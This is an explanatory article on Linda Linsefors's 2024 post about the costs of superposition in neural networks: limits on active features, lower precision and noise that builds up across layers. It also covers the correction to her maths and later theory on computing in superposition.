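# Linda Linsefors on the costs of superposition in neural networks

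## What superposition was expected to do, 2022 to early 2024

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". The idea matters for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, because it may explain why single neurons are so hard to understand. Between 2022 and early 2024 it also encouraged high expectations of how much a network can hold, since simple geometry suggests that the number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In March 2024 the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors responded to those expectations in *Some costs of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where she argued that representing the extra features requires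 a trade-off elsewhere.

### Neurons, features and readouts

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer with n neurons produces a list of n activations, which one can picture as an arrow in n-dimensional space.

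Some neurons stand for one feature, such as the neurons researchers have found in image models that respond to curves and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024), another LessWrong post, collects examples, including neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older language model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them.

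The best-known account of why this happens is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. It assumes that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that these directions need not line up with neurons. Each feature present in the input adds its own direction to the layer's activations, scaled by the feature's value. A weighted sum of the activations, with weights that match the direction, recovers that value. This is called a linear readout. Every neuron in the next layer begins by computing such a weighted sum, so the next layer can use a feature stored as a direction in a single step.

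If all the directions are at right angles, reading one feature doesn't interfere with reading another, but n dimensions can hold only n such directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. Some neurons must then respond to more than one feature.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If you take a handful of features at right angles to each other and rotate them together away from the neurons, every neuron becomes polysemantic, but there is still no superposition. The 2024 post on polysemanticity gives another case, a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers. Its neurons respond to both numbers, although there are only two features to represent. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition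 without reference to neurons. It requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the overlap with three colours and only two dimensions to represent them. Suppose red, green and blue each have an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. The readout of one colour then picks up minus one half of any other colour present, a false signal called interference.

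| Colours present | Linear readouts (red, green, blue) | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the ReLU removes the interference completely. With two, the right colours come through at half strength, and with three the arrows cancel and nothing is left. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often colours occur together. If each colour appears on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 2 percent of the inputs that contain red also contain another colour, and the first row of the table describes the rest. Sparsity, the condition that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input, makes overlap tolerable.

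The ReLU matters just as much. Shi and colleagues discuss an even smaller case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

In two dimensions the overlaps are large, but they need not be in a wide layer. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, yet the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The usual reference for this fact is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. In plain words, one can move any m points from a space of however many dimensions into a space of n dimensions, and keep every distance between them correct to within a fraction ε, as long as

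n ≥ 8 ln(m)/ε².

Let the points be the tips of m perpendicular arrows of length 1, together with the origin. After the move the lengths and distances have hardly changed, so the arrows must still stand at nearly right angles. (Strictly, ε measures an error in length. Linsefors works out in a footnote that the cosine of the angle between two arrows can reach about 3.4 times ε.)

Rearranged, the formula allows up to exp(ε²n/8) directions in a layer of n neurons. With ε at 0.1, a layer of 10,000 neurons can have up to about 270,000 directions and a layer of 20,000 can have up to about 72 billion, because doubling the width squares the number.

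Elhage and colleagues cited the lemma as a reason to find superposition plausible, along with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Neither result is about trained networks. The lemma guarantees that the directions exist, but not how many features can be active at once before interference makes them unrecoverable. Compressed sensing addresses this, but its strongest guarantees rely on a decoder that solves an optimization problem. According to Shi and colleagues, such a decoder can work with a width roughly proportional to the number of active features, while a single linear map that must work for every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of that number.

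### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to store features this way. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they used artificial ones. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network was trained to compress the features into a layer with fewer neurons than features, then reconstruct them with a linear readout, a bias and a ReLU. Each feature had an "importance", which set how heavily errors on it counted in training.

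The simplest version had five features and two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a false reading of about +0.31 for each neighbour. A ReLU alone does not reduce this positive error, but a negative bias does. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the bias lets the model discard small amounts of noise, though it also shrinks the true values.

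They found much the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20. Without the final ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it switched into superposition abruptly, which the paper describes as a phase change. They also trained a small network to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, which showed that a network could do at least one kind of calculation on such features as well as store them.

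From these results, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that the networks in practical use are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, a trained model approximates an imagined, much bigger one in which every feature has its own neuron and there is no interference. Their experiments show only that superposition occurs in small ReLU networks when the data are sparse by design, and they wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The hypothesis was still attractive for language models, because writing text draws on a vast number of concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) still treats superposition as apparently necessary to explain how well the models perform.

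*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces sparse autoencoders to the hope of recovering a layer's full list of feature directions, if its activations are sums of a few directions from a much longer list. Researchers train these wider, separate networks to rebuild the layer's activations from a small number of active units, expecting each unit to match one feature.

### January 2024: computing with stored features

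A network stores features and also combines them into new ones. Except for a few special tasks like the absolute value, no one had explained how it could do this while everything stayed in superposition. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) tried to explain it in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, which they posted in January as a lightly edited version of about four months of private notes.

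Their central problem is the "Universal AND". The input is a set of true-or-false features, only a few of them true at once. A single ReLU layer has to compute the AND of every pair, using as few neurons as possible, so that a linear readout can recover each answer with a small error. One of their examples is a "Will Smith" feature, which is true when the previous word is "Will" and the current word is "Smith". Any other true-or-false function can be built as a weighted sum of ANDs of its inputs. "Exactly one of a and b", for example, equals a + b − 2(a AND b).

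The obvious solution spends one neuron on each pair, which for 1,000 features means 499,500 neurons. The January construction shares neurons instead:

- Each feature connects to a random subset of the neurons, always with weight 1.
- Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of the features connected to it are true.
- To read off "a AND b", one averages the neurons that happen to connect to both a and b.

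If a and b are both true, each of those neurons outputs 2 − 1 = 1, so their average is also 1, apart from small additions from other features. If only a is true, the neurons stay at zero, except for the few that also connect to a third feature that is true. Sparsity keeps these exceptions rare. The error shrinks as the number of features grows, and the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

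This claim is about very large networks. One reader tried the recipe on 100 features and 100 neurons and got a connection probability of about 2.12, which is impossible. The authors replied that they had designed the constructions for the limit of large width, with no guarantee at any particular size, to show that such algorithms exist. They expected real networks to do something messier and perhaps more efficient.

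The problems get harder when one layer feeds another, because the first layer's outputs are themselves in superposition. Each neuron in the second layer receives a little interference from every active feature along with its intended signal, and neurons begin to misfire once each connects to more features than, roughly, the number of input dimensions. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni therefore gave up on computing every AND of a potentially exponential number of stored features. Their modified version computes only a chosen list of ANDs, at most about as many as the width of one layer times the width of the next. A gap between storage and computation was therefore already visible in January 2024, since a layer could store exponentially many features but, in this construction, the network could compute only a roughly quadratic number of operations on them.

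Even that was for one layer at a time. Without careful management of the interference, they warned, errors would probably spread from layer to layer and "eventually become unmanageable". How this happens and how to prevent it was "beyond the scope of this work", and they listed it among the open directions. (A formal proof for networks of many layers followed in July.)

The post nonetheless impressed a commenter who claimed to be "a vocal critic of the whole concept of superposition" and wrote that it "has changed my mind a lot". To this critic, the earlier work had seemed to show only that one can pack many sparse variables into a space and look them up again. The critic found that unsurprising and thought n ordinary summary variables could describe it just as well, but thought general computation on the packed variables would be different and very useful to a language model. The critic's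 change of mind was conditional on the ideas surviving further research on error tolerance.

Another comment in the discussion objected to treating interference as random noise that tends to cancel. Once the weights are fixed, the directions are no longer random, and the same inputs produce the same errors every time. A ReLU layer also has no negative outputs, so the directions of the features it computes tend to overlap positively, and their interference adds up instead of cancelling. After discussing this with Mendel, the commenter reported that a bias could help, but that ANDs sharing an input would still overlap positively.

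Researchers already knew that superposition has drawbacks. A 2023 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described the extreme case, in which four neurons distinguish 16 unrelated objects just as four bits distinguish 16 numbers, and mentioned that such dense codes have many drawbacks. Researchers expected real networks to use a milder, sparse kind of superposition. In early 2024 it was still unclear how serious the drawbacks of this kind were, and whether a network with many layers could work despite them.

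## March 2024: the three costs and the error in the mathematics

Linsefors published her post, which takes about three minutes to read, on 3 March 2024. She wrote that she didn't expect it to contain anything novel, but that some of it seemed not to be widely known among the people she had talked to. She called the maths "very hand-wavey" and expected it to be correct to within about a factor of ten.

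Linsefors accepts the geometry behind the optimistic view, but she wrote that superposition "is not magic". The extra directions don't let a layer hold more information. Using them means that fewer features can be active at once, their values are less precise, and noise may build up from layer to layer. The post is about storing features, and it covers computation only in connection with the build-up of noise.

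### What the post assumes

Linsefors uses the usual definition of superposition, in which a network stores features as almost orthogonal directions. A layer has n neurons and m possible features, of which at most l are active on any one input. She first assumes that each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The next layer recovers each feature's value with a linear readout.

One commenter doubted that it was enough to consider linear storage, since a real network could also store a feature in a form that takes several layers to decode, or not store it at all. The commenter thought that the difference in cost between these options was what mattered, and that it would depend on the particular network and its training, making it very hard to put into a formula. Linsefors replied that the next layer can directly use only what it can read linearly. If a feature takes several layers to decode,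 the network has to unpack it and then represent it again in a linearly readable form.

Her requirement that the directions be almost orthogonal is slightly stricter than necessary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes the direction along which a layer represents a feature from the weights that read it. Interference arises only when one feature's direction overlaps with another feature's readout weights. The directions for "cat" and "happy" can be far from perpendicular, and the layer can still keep the two features apart perfectly, as long as the readout for each is perpendicular to the direction of the other. But if all the directions and readouts have a length close to 1, the directions must be almost orthogonal, as Linsefors requires.

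### Fewer features at a time

To estimate how much two features interfere, Linsefors solved the formula of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the error:

ε = √(8 ln m / n).

Linsefors treated ε as the typical noise that one active feature adds to the readout of any other. If l features are active, their contributions partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. She assumed that they add up like a random walk. Someone who takes l steps, each forwards or backwards at random, typically ends up about √l steps from the start, so the total noise is about ε√l.

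An active feature has a readout of 1. For this signal to be stronger than the noise, ε√l must be less than 1, and preferably much less. Rearranging gives a limit on the number of features that can be active at once:

l < n/(8 ln m).

Since at least one feature has to be active for the layer to be useful, the same condition with l = 1 limits the number of possible features to m < exp(n/8).

In a layer with 10,000 neurons and a million possible features, ten of them active, ε is about 0.105 and the total noise is about 0.33, so an active feature still stands out clearly. The limit is about 90 active features. Raising the number of possible features, m, to a trillion only halves this limit, to about 45, because the formula depends on the logarithm of m. A layer can therefore have many more possible features, and the main requirement is that almost all of them are off at any given moment.

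Linsefors thought that researchers already knew about this restriction. She included it mainly because she needed the formula for her next point.

### Fewer distinguishable values

Many features are more than on or off. A text can be slightly or extremely angry, and a network might represent the degree of anger by how far the activations extend along the feature's direction. Suppose the largest possible value is a. Other active features can then be as large as a too, and the noise grows to aε√l. The number of values that the next layer can tell apart is at most the largest value divided by the noise:

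a/(aε√l) = √(n/(8 l ln m)).

The amplitude a cancels out, so making all the activations larger doesn't solve the problem. In the example with ten active features, the formula gives about three distinguishable levels. At the limit of 90 active features it gives only one, meaning the noise is as large as the signal. Linsefors called features in a crowded layer "boolean-ish", after Boolean variables, which are either true or false.

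Linsefors compared the features to floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. She did not mean that networks store values in discrete steps. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, but one can treat them as continuous for most purposes. In a layer with superposition, the limit on precision comes from interference rather than from the number format.

This led her to guess that interference explains why trained networks lose little performance when engineers run them with less precise numbers. If interference already blurs the activations, rounding them more coarsely destroys little that the network could have used. She offered no evidence for this explanation, and put "citation needed" after the observation itself.

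### Noise from layer to layer

The formulas for sparsity and precision describe a single layer. In a network with many layers, each layer takes in the interference from the one before and adds its own. Linsefors thought the noise would probably grow with each layer unless some error correction mechanism removed it. She expected networks to have a way to deal with this, but did not know what it was or how much of the activation space and computation it would use.

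She gave no formula for this cost, although she considered it very relevant to whether one should expect superposition to be common in neural networks. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had left much the same question open in January. Linsefors later helped to work out an answer in her research on computation.

### The error

The post drew a fairly small response. LessWrong's list of posts on superposition shows it with 46 points and 11 comments, compared with 205 points for the January framework. One reader wrote that the limit on l was probably crucial for working out how many features a network can hold in superposition. Two others found problems with the formula behind the limit.

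jacob_drori, in a comment now listed under *All of jacob_drori's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that the typical overlap between two random directions in n dimensions is n^(−1/2), or one divided by the square root of n. The factor √(8 ln m) should not be there, and without it the limit on active features becomes l < n.

The figure of n^(−1/2) can be checked by choosing axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The overlap is then a single coordinate of the second direction. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square is 1/n on average. Kushkuley (2021) states the same result for random directions in *A Remark on Random Vectors and Irreducible Representations* and extends it to more abstract settings.

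The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma instead guarantees that no pair among the m directions has an error larger than ε. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who had commented on Linsefors's draft, suggested in the discussion that this guarantee explained the extra factor. The more features there are, the harder it is to choose directions so that no two interfere strongly. Bushnaq was not sure whether the typical pair or the worst pair mattered more in practice.

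A direction's largest overlap with any other direction can be much larger than its typical overlap. *how much superposition is there* calculates this largest overlap for random directions and finds that the formula matches simulations. The calculation goes up to ten trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions. At that size, the typical overlap is about 0.011, while a standard approximation puts the largest at about 0.08, more than seven times as large.

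Another reader tried Linsefors's formula on a layer with 100 neurons and 100 features and got a maximum of 2.7 active features. But 100 neurons have room for 100 perpendicular directions, so all the features can be active at once without interference. Linsefors agreed that the formula was wrong by almost two orders of magnitude in this case, "which is not great". She had assumed that the actual interference would be about as large as the upper bound, but here it was zero.

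This example and jacob_drori's objection expose slightly different weaknesses. A network doesn't have to use random directions, and when the features barely outnumber the neurons, it can do much better. For any arrangement of m directions, the average squared overlap is at least

(m − n)/(n(m − 1)),

an inequality known as the Welch bound. This is zero when m equals n, but close to 1/n when m is much larger. With a million features and 10,000 neurons, no arrangement can therefore bring the typical overlap much below 0.01, and random directions are about as good as any by this measure.

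In reply to jacob_drori, Linsefors wrote that she had assumed the typical noise was of the same order of magnitude as the worst case, and now thought this was wrong when m is large. She had stated the assumption in a footnote to the post. She still expected her qualitative claims about what a network gives up for superposition to hold, because she had reasons for them beyond the maths, but her estimate of how much it gives up needed correcting. She said she might redo the calculation more carefully if she found the time.

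### What the correction changes

In the example with 10,000 neurons, a million features and ten of them active, the typical overlap is 0.01. The total noise on a feature is then about 0.01 × √10, or 0.03, instead of 0.33, so the next layer can distinguish about 32 levels instead of three. The original estimate of precision was therefore too low by a factor of √(8 ln m), which is about ten here and grows slowly with the number of features. "Boolean-ish" no longer describes a feature well, although 32 levels is still much coarser than an ordinary floating-point number.

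The limit on active features holds up better. Linsefors suggested in her reply that one should probably use the typical case when adding up noise and the worst case when calculating how many features fit. Neither the post nor the replies include this calculation, which is short.

Suppose the next layer treats a feature as on if its readout is above one half. With random directions, the noise on any one feature follows roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(l/n). Among m such readouts, the largest error is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. If every feature is to stay on the correct side of the threshold, one needs

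√(2 ln(m) l/n) < 1/2,

and squaring both sides gives l < n/(8 ln m), exactly the limit in the post. (The 8 depends on putting the threshold at one half. A different threshold would change the constant but not the rest of the formula.)

The table applies the same bell curve to the example. The last column gives the average number of absent features that the next layer would wrongly treat as present.

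| Active features | Typical noise | Distinguishable levels | False detections among a million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 32 | practically none |
| 90 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 0.13 | 7 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 3 | about 57,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | about 305,000 |

At 90 active features, the layer makes a mistake on roughly one input in fifteen. At 180, it detects about 100 false features along with the real ones. At 1,000, which is well within the corrected limit of l < n, false detections outnumber real features by more than fifty to one. The limit l < n is only the condition for the noise on a single feature to be smaller than its signal. A network that has to identify which of a million features are present must stay near Linsefors's original limit.

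Her limit still allows rare failures because it assumes that the interference from different features partly cancels, and an unlucky combination could push many errors in the same direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* addresses what a layer needs for the readouts to be accurate for every possible combination of active features. Its proof bounds the chance that any two random directions overlap strongly. In the example, there is at least a 99 percent chance that no two of the million directions overlap by more than about 0.08. In that case, six active features can't produce an error above one half even if all their interference points the same way, but the guarantee doesn't hold for seven.

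This simple argument can guarantee only six active features, but no choice of directions and readouts does fundamentally better, because the required width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. The paper also shows that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store under this requirement. The maximum number of active features in the example could therefore be around six if the network has to get every combination right, or around 90 if it has to get only nearly all of them right.

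All these figures assume that features have unrelated directions and occur independently. In a separate discussion, jacob_drori took the directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 10 of GPT-2 small and measured how much each overlapped with its closest neighbours. They overlapped much more than random directions did, even with their tenth and hundredth closest neighbours. If the autoencoder's directions match the features that GPT-2 uses, interference between some features in a real language model is worse than the n^(−1/2) figure. A commenter on Linsefors's post wanted to add a parameter for how statistically dependent the features are, since related features may often be active together.

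The correction doesn't remove the problem of noise over many layers either, because small errors on individual features can add up if the network passes them all on. Suppose the next layer takes the readouts of all million features, each with an error of about 0.03, and stores them again along new random directions without cleaning them up. Each error then interferes with every other feature, and together they produce noise of about 0.3, ten times as much as before. One more such layer would raise it to about 3, well above the signal.

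### Why superposition may still be worth the cost

Linsefors concluded that superposition was probably still beneficial in practice, even though a layer in superposition can hold less information in principle. Its activations have to stay inside a limited ball around zero because the interference otherwise becomes too large, whereas without superposition each neuron can take any value in its range, independently of the others.

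The loss can be large. If 10,000 neurons each store one on/off feature, the layer can hold 10,000 bits. If it instead stores a million on/off features with 90 active at once, the choice of which 90 are active conveys only about 1,300 bits.

But a network doesn't benefit from capacity it can't use. Linsefors argued that a lot of information about the world is closer to yes-or-no than to a precise number, so the loss of precision often matters little. Information about one's current situation also tends to be sparse, since most things that could be present are not. If a layer reserves one neuron for each of 10,000 features out of a million, most of those neurons are idle on any given input, and the layer has no room for the other 990,000 features. For this kind of information, she expected superposition to let a network store more of what it needs. She called the compounding of noise "the big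 unknown" and wrote that others were already working on it.

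## From storing features to computing with them, August 2024 to June 2025

By mid-2025, theorists had a fairly clear answer to the problem of compounding noise. A network can compute in superposition across many layers if it keeps removing interference. But the number of computations it can perform grows only roughly with the square of its width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially.

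### Cleaning up between layers

In August 2024, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, now joined by Lawrence Chan, turned the notes on their January framework into a formal paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The paper describes a network that alternates between layers that compute and layers that correct errors.

Researchers often call a feature linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, even if the gap is tiny. Hänni and colleagues proved that two features can both pass this test even though no further ReLU layer makes their AND pass it. They therefore set a stricter standard for storing a feature, requiring every readout to stay within a small error of 0 or 1 on every input.

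Readouts this accurate can be rounded. The function

2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾),

for example, is 0 for every x below ¼ and 1 for every x above ¾, so two neurons can turn a reading of 0.9 back into 1. A layer in superposition has too few neurons to spend two on each feature. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues shares its neurons among the features by combining a rounding step with a random code. Ignoring logarithms, a network of width n can then imitate a circuit with about n^1.5 logic gates in each layer, and the circuit's depth can be any fixed power of its width.

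The exponent 1.5 comes from the limit on error correction. A computing layer leaves errors of about 1/√n in the readouts, and a correction layer for m features can remove errors up to about n^(1/4)/√m. The correction therefore works only while m is below about n^1.5. A different way of correcting errors might allow more features.

For 10,000 neurons, n^1.5 is a million. But the required width grows with the square of the number of active features. With ten active, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives only 1,000 gates per layer, so the advantage appears only in much wider networks. The guarantee also excludes a small fraction of inputs, and Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

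Hänni and colleagues also found that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Interpretability researchers therefore can't conclude that a network uses an AND just because they find it in the activations.

### A limit from counting parameters

In September, Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved an upper limit by considering how much information the weights must contain, without tracking the noise.

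Suppose a single network design must be able to compute any list of m ANDs, with only the weights changing between lists. The weights must then specify the list, which takes at least about m log m bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each n neurons wide, has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs.

The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the network does its calculations, and a more involved version covers networks that give wrong answers on some inputs. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It computes the ANDs exactly, so one can chain copies of it to any depth without accumulating errors. Their basic design assumes a small, fixed number of active features. Allowing v active features requires a network larger by a further factor of about v·2^v,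 along with a logarithm. For ten active features, v·2^v is more than 10,000.

As Shi and colleagues explain, this limit applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A single specialised function can need far fewer neurons. For example, the Universal AND of Hänni and colleagues computes the AND of every pair among m features with only about √m neurons, so n neurons produce far more than n² results. This doesn't contradict the limit, because "every pair" is one fixed task and the weights don't have to record which pairs to use.

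A language model probably has to deal with something closer to an arbitrary list, since no general rule determines, for example, which pairs of words are the names of famous actors. If so, the quadratic limit is more relevant, although neither proof establishes how regular a trained model's operations are.

### Packing small networks into a large one

The theory covered only logic gates until October 2024, when Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended it in *Circuits in Superposition* to small networks that can perform any task. They called these networks circuits and described how to embed many of them in one larger network that runs only a few on any given input.

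They concluded that the larger network needs at least as many parameters as all the circuits combined, multiplied by the number of active circuits and a logarithmic factor. They summarised this as "no superposition in parameter space". Although a network can have more features than neurons, it can't perform more distinct operations than it has parameters.

The construction in *Circuits in Superposition* gave each circuit neuron several copies, so that the average would stay roughly correct if a few copies misfired. However, the error calculation included only the interference that arises within a layer, and left out errors carried over from the layer before. A commenter on the post got the same noise for one layer but found that it "grows too much from layer to layer", and added that Bushnaq had suggested a different embedding that seemed to work. A note on the post, dated August 2025, says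 that some of the maths was wrong but that the main conclusions change little.

### The repaired construction

On 30 June 2025, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, published the repair. They reserve the term "computation in superposition" for networks that perform more computations than they have neurons, on features in superposition, across several layers. Their set-up has four quantities:

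- T is the number of circuits.
- d is the number of neurons in each layer of a circuit.
- D is the number of neurons in each layer of the large network, which is less than the circuits' combined total of Td.
- z is the largest number of circuits active on any one input.

They assume that z is much smaller than D/d and that small amounts of noise don't switch on an inactive circuit. A negative bias can stop the noise from doing so, as in the toy models of 2022. They also assume, mainly to simplify the calculation, that all the neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

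The large network has S copies of each circuit neuron and averages them to read its value. Neurons from the same circuit never share a network neuron, because they are often active together. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron, so an active circuit neuron can shift the reading of another by no more than 1/S of the value it writes. The allocation changes at random from layer to layer. Otherwise, the same circuits would keep disturbing each other, a problem that Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed only when they wrote the code.

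More copies give better protection, but only a limited number fit. A circuit neuron with S copies uses up S(S − 1)/2 pairs of network neurons, and no other circuit may use the same pair. In a network with D = 1,000, d = 1 and T = 10,000, S can therefore be at most 10. Linsefors first got this bound, with its proof, from ChatGPT. The later hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition* used six copies.

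### Following the noise

The same example, with ten active circuits, shows how the noise develops. Each circuit is a chain of single neurons, and the correct signal has a size of about 1.

There is no error in the inputs, because one can choose how to embed them and can do each circuit's first multiplication in advance. In layer 1, active circuits leak into the others through the neurons they share. The typical leak from one active circuit is √(d/D), whatever the value of S, since extra copies make collisions more frequent but weaker. The leaks from z active circuits add up like a random walk to

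√(zd/D),

or 0.1 in the example. With d = 1, this is the same as the corrected noise for stored features, √(l/n).

Layer 2 is where computing becomes more expensive than storing. An inactive circuit has no signal, but its weights are still in the network. They process the leak as if it were a real input and write the result to neurons that active circuits also use. The noise thus returns to the active circuits by way of the inactive ones. Nearly all T circuits contribute, so the leak grows by a factor of √(Td/D), and the noise in an active circuit becomes

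√(Td/D) × √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

In the example, the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.32.

Without suppression, the same multiplication would happen at every layer. Since a network in superposition has Td larger than D, the factor is greater than 1. For a million features in 10,000 neurons, the factor is 10, the same as when a layer simply reads and stores all the features again.

The flat part of the ReLU prevents this. A neuron that belongs only to inactive circuits receives only noise, and if the noise is below its threshold, its output is exactly zero. With six copies per circuit neuron, ten active circuits use at most 60 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, and the other 940 or more pass nothing on. Noise can still enter the active circuits through their own neurons, but very little travels from one inactive circuit to another.

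In the table, all unknown constants are set to 1, so only the pattern is reliable.

| Layer | Inactive circuits, with suppression | Active circuits, with suppression | Active circuits, without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The noise in inactive circuits resets at each layer. Active circuits still accumulate noise in proportion to the square root of the number of layers after the first, and in this example the noise reaches the size of the signal by layer 11. A deeper network would have to hold fewer circuits or have its active circuits correct some of their own errors.

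### Exponential storage, quadratic computation

For the typical error to be smaller than the signal, T must be below about D²/(zd²), which is 100,000 in the example. If every active circuit has to be right on every input, the limit is stricter. There are so many possible combinations of active circuits that the largest error is about √(z log T) times the typical one. Up to logarithms, this gives the main result of Linsefors and Bushnaq:

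T ≈ D²/(z²d²).

For comparison, they estimate that a layer can store about

(1/d) × exp(D/(8zd))

sets of d features. The formula comes from the limit on active features in Linsefors's 2024 post, which survived the correction. One puts in zd active features among Td possible ones and solves for T.

The table uses d = 1 and z = 10. Its last column includes the log T factor that the short formula leaves out.

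| Width D | Features stored | Circuits computed, by the short formula | Circuits computed, with log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 270,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| 2,000 | 72 billion | 40,000 | 4,700 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^54 | 1,000,000 | 88,000 |

At a width of 1,000, the logarithm removes most of the benefit of computing in superposition, and the constants missing from the formula could easily cancel the rest. A network of the same width could run 1,000 circuits with no interference by using one neuron for each. At a width of 10,000, the network can still run almost nine times as many circuits as it has neurons.

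The quadratic growth can be interpreted as a limit on weights. Each layer of the large network has D² weights and each layer of a circuit has d², and the circuits together can't have more weights than the network that contains them. Adler and Shavit reached nearly the same limit by counting bits, which makes the quadratic growth more convincing.

The factor of z² is less general, but there is a second reason for it in this construction. In the worst case, an inactive circuit shares a neuron with every active one, and the leak is z/S. To keep the leak below 1, the network needs more than z copies of each circuit neuron, and the limit on S allows that only if T is below about D²/(z²d²).

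The calculation treats the circuits as unrelated. Circuits that do similar things could share some machinery, which might save space, but their errors could add up systematically instead of partly cancelling. Linsefors and Bushnaq also caution that the result might not apply directly to circuits that use each other's outputs.

### Which limits depend on the readout

Hänni and colleagues get n^1.5 and Adler and Shavit get roughly n², possibly because they use the stored features differently. Hänni and colleagues keep approximate linear readouts, whose errors must stay small enough for the correction layer to handle, while Adler and Shavit use a threshold to recover exact yes-or-no values.

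The typical error of a linear readout has a minimum, as do the overlaps between directions. When features far outnumber neurons, the minimum error is close to √(l/n). *The Ball and the Box* (2026), which studies what a layer of threshold units can compute from stored features, gives the same order of interference. But a threshold removes small errors, so a network can recover yes-or-no features exactly even though their linear readouts are always slightly wrong.

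Some of the limits, including the minimum noise and the number of levels the next layer can distinguish, thus apply only to linear readouts. The limit from counting parameters applies to any readout. The exponent of 1.5 reflects the tolerance of one particular correction layer.

Still, the readout can't explain the whole difference between n^1.5 and n². Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout whose error always stays below one half also gives exact answers when followed by a threshold. The results differ in their tasks, the number of active features and the inputs that the guarantees cover, among other things, so they are better understood as answers to different questions.

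A threshold also helps only if the correct value is known to be one of a few possibilities. Rounding would destroy a graded feature, such as how angry a text is. An inactive circuit should be at zero, but an active one may be computing with any value, so Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction can clean up inactive circuits more easily.

### Few neurons per circuit

Each circuit in the construction uses only a small fraction of the network's neurons, and Linsefors expects this to hold much more widely. A neuron that lets an active circuit's signal through also lets noise through. If every circuit used a random half of the neurons, ten active circuits would together use about 99.9 percent of them, so almost nothing would stop noise from spreading between the inactive circuits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) similarly observes that the earlier constructions generally rely on sparse weights to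 limit interference.

Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that a network can also suppress noise with active neurons. For example, the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays at 1 when x is above 1, although both neurons are active. Suppressing noise therefore doesn't require that few neurons be active overall. In GPT-2, about 20 percent of the neurons in the ReLU-like layers are active at a time, many more than in this construction.

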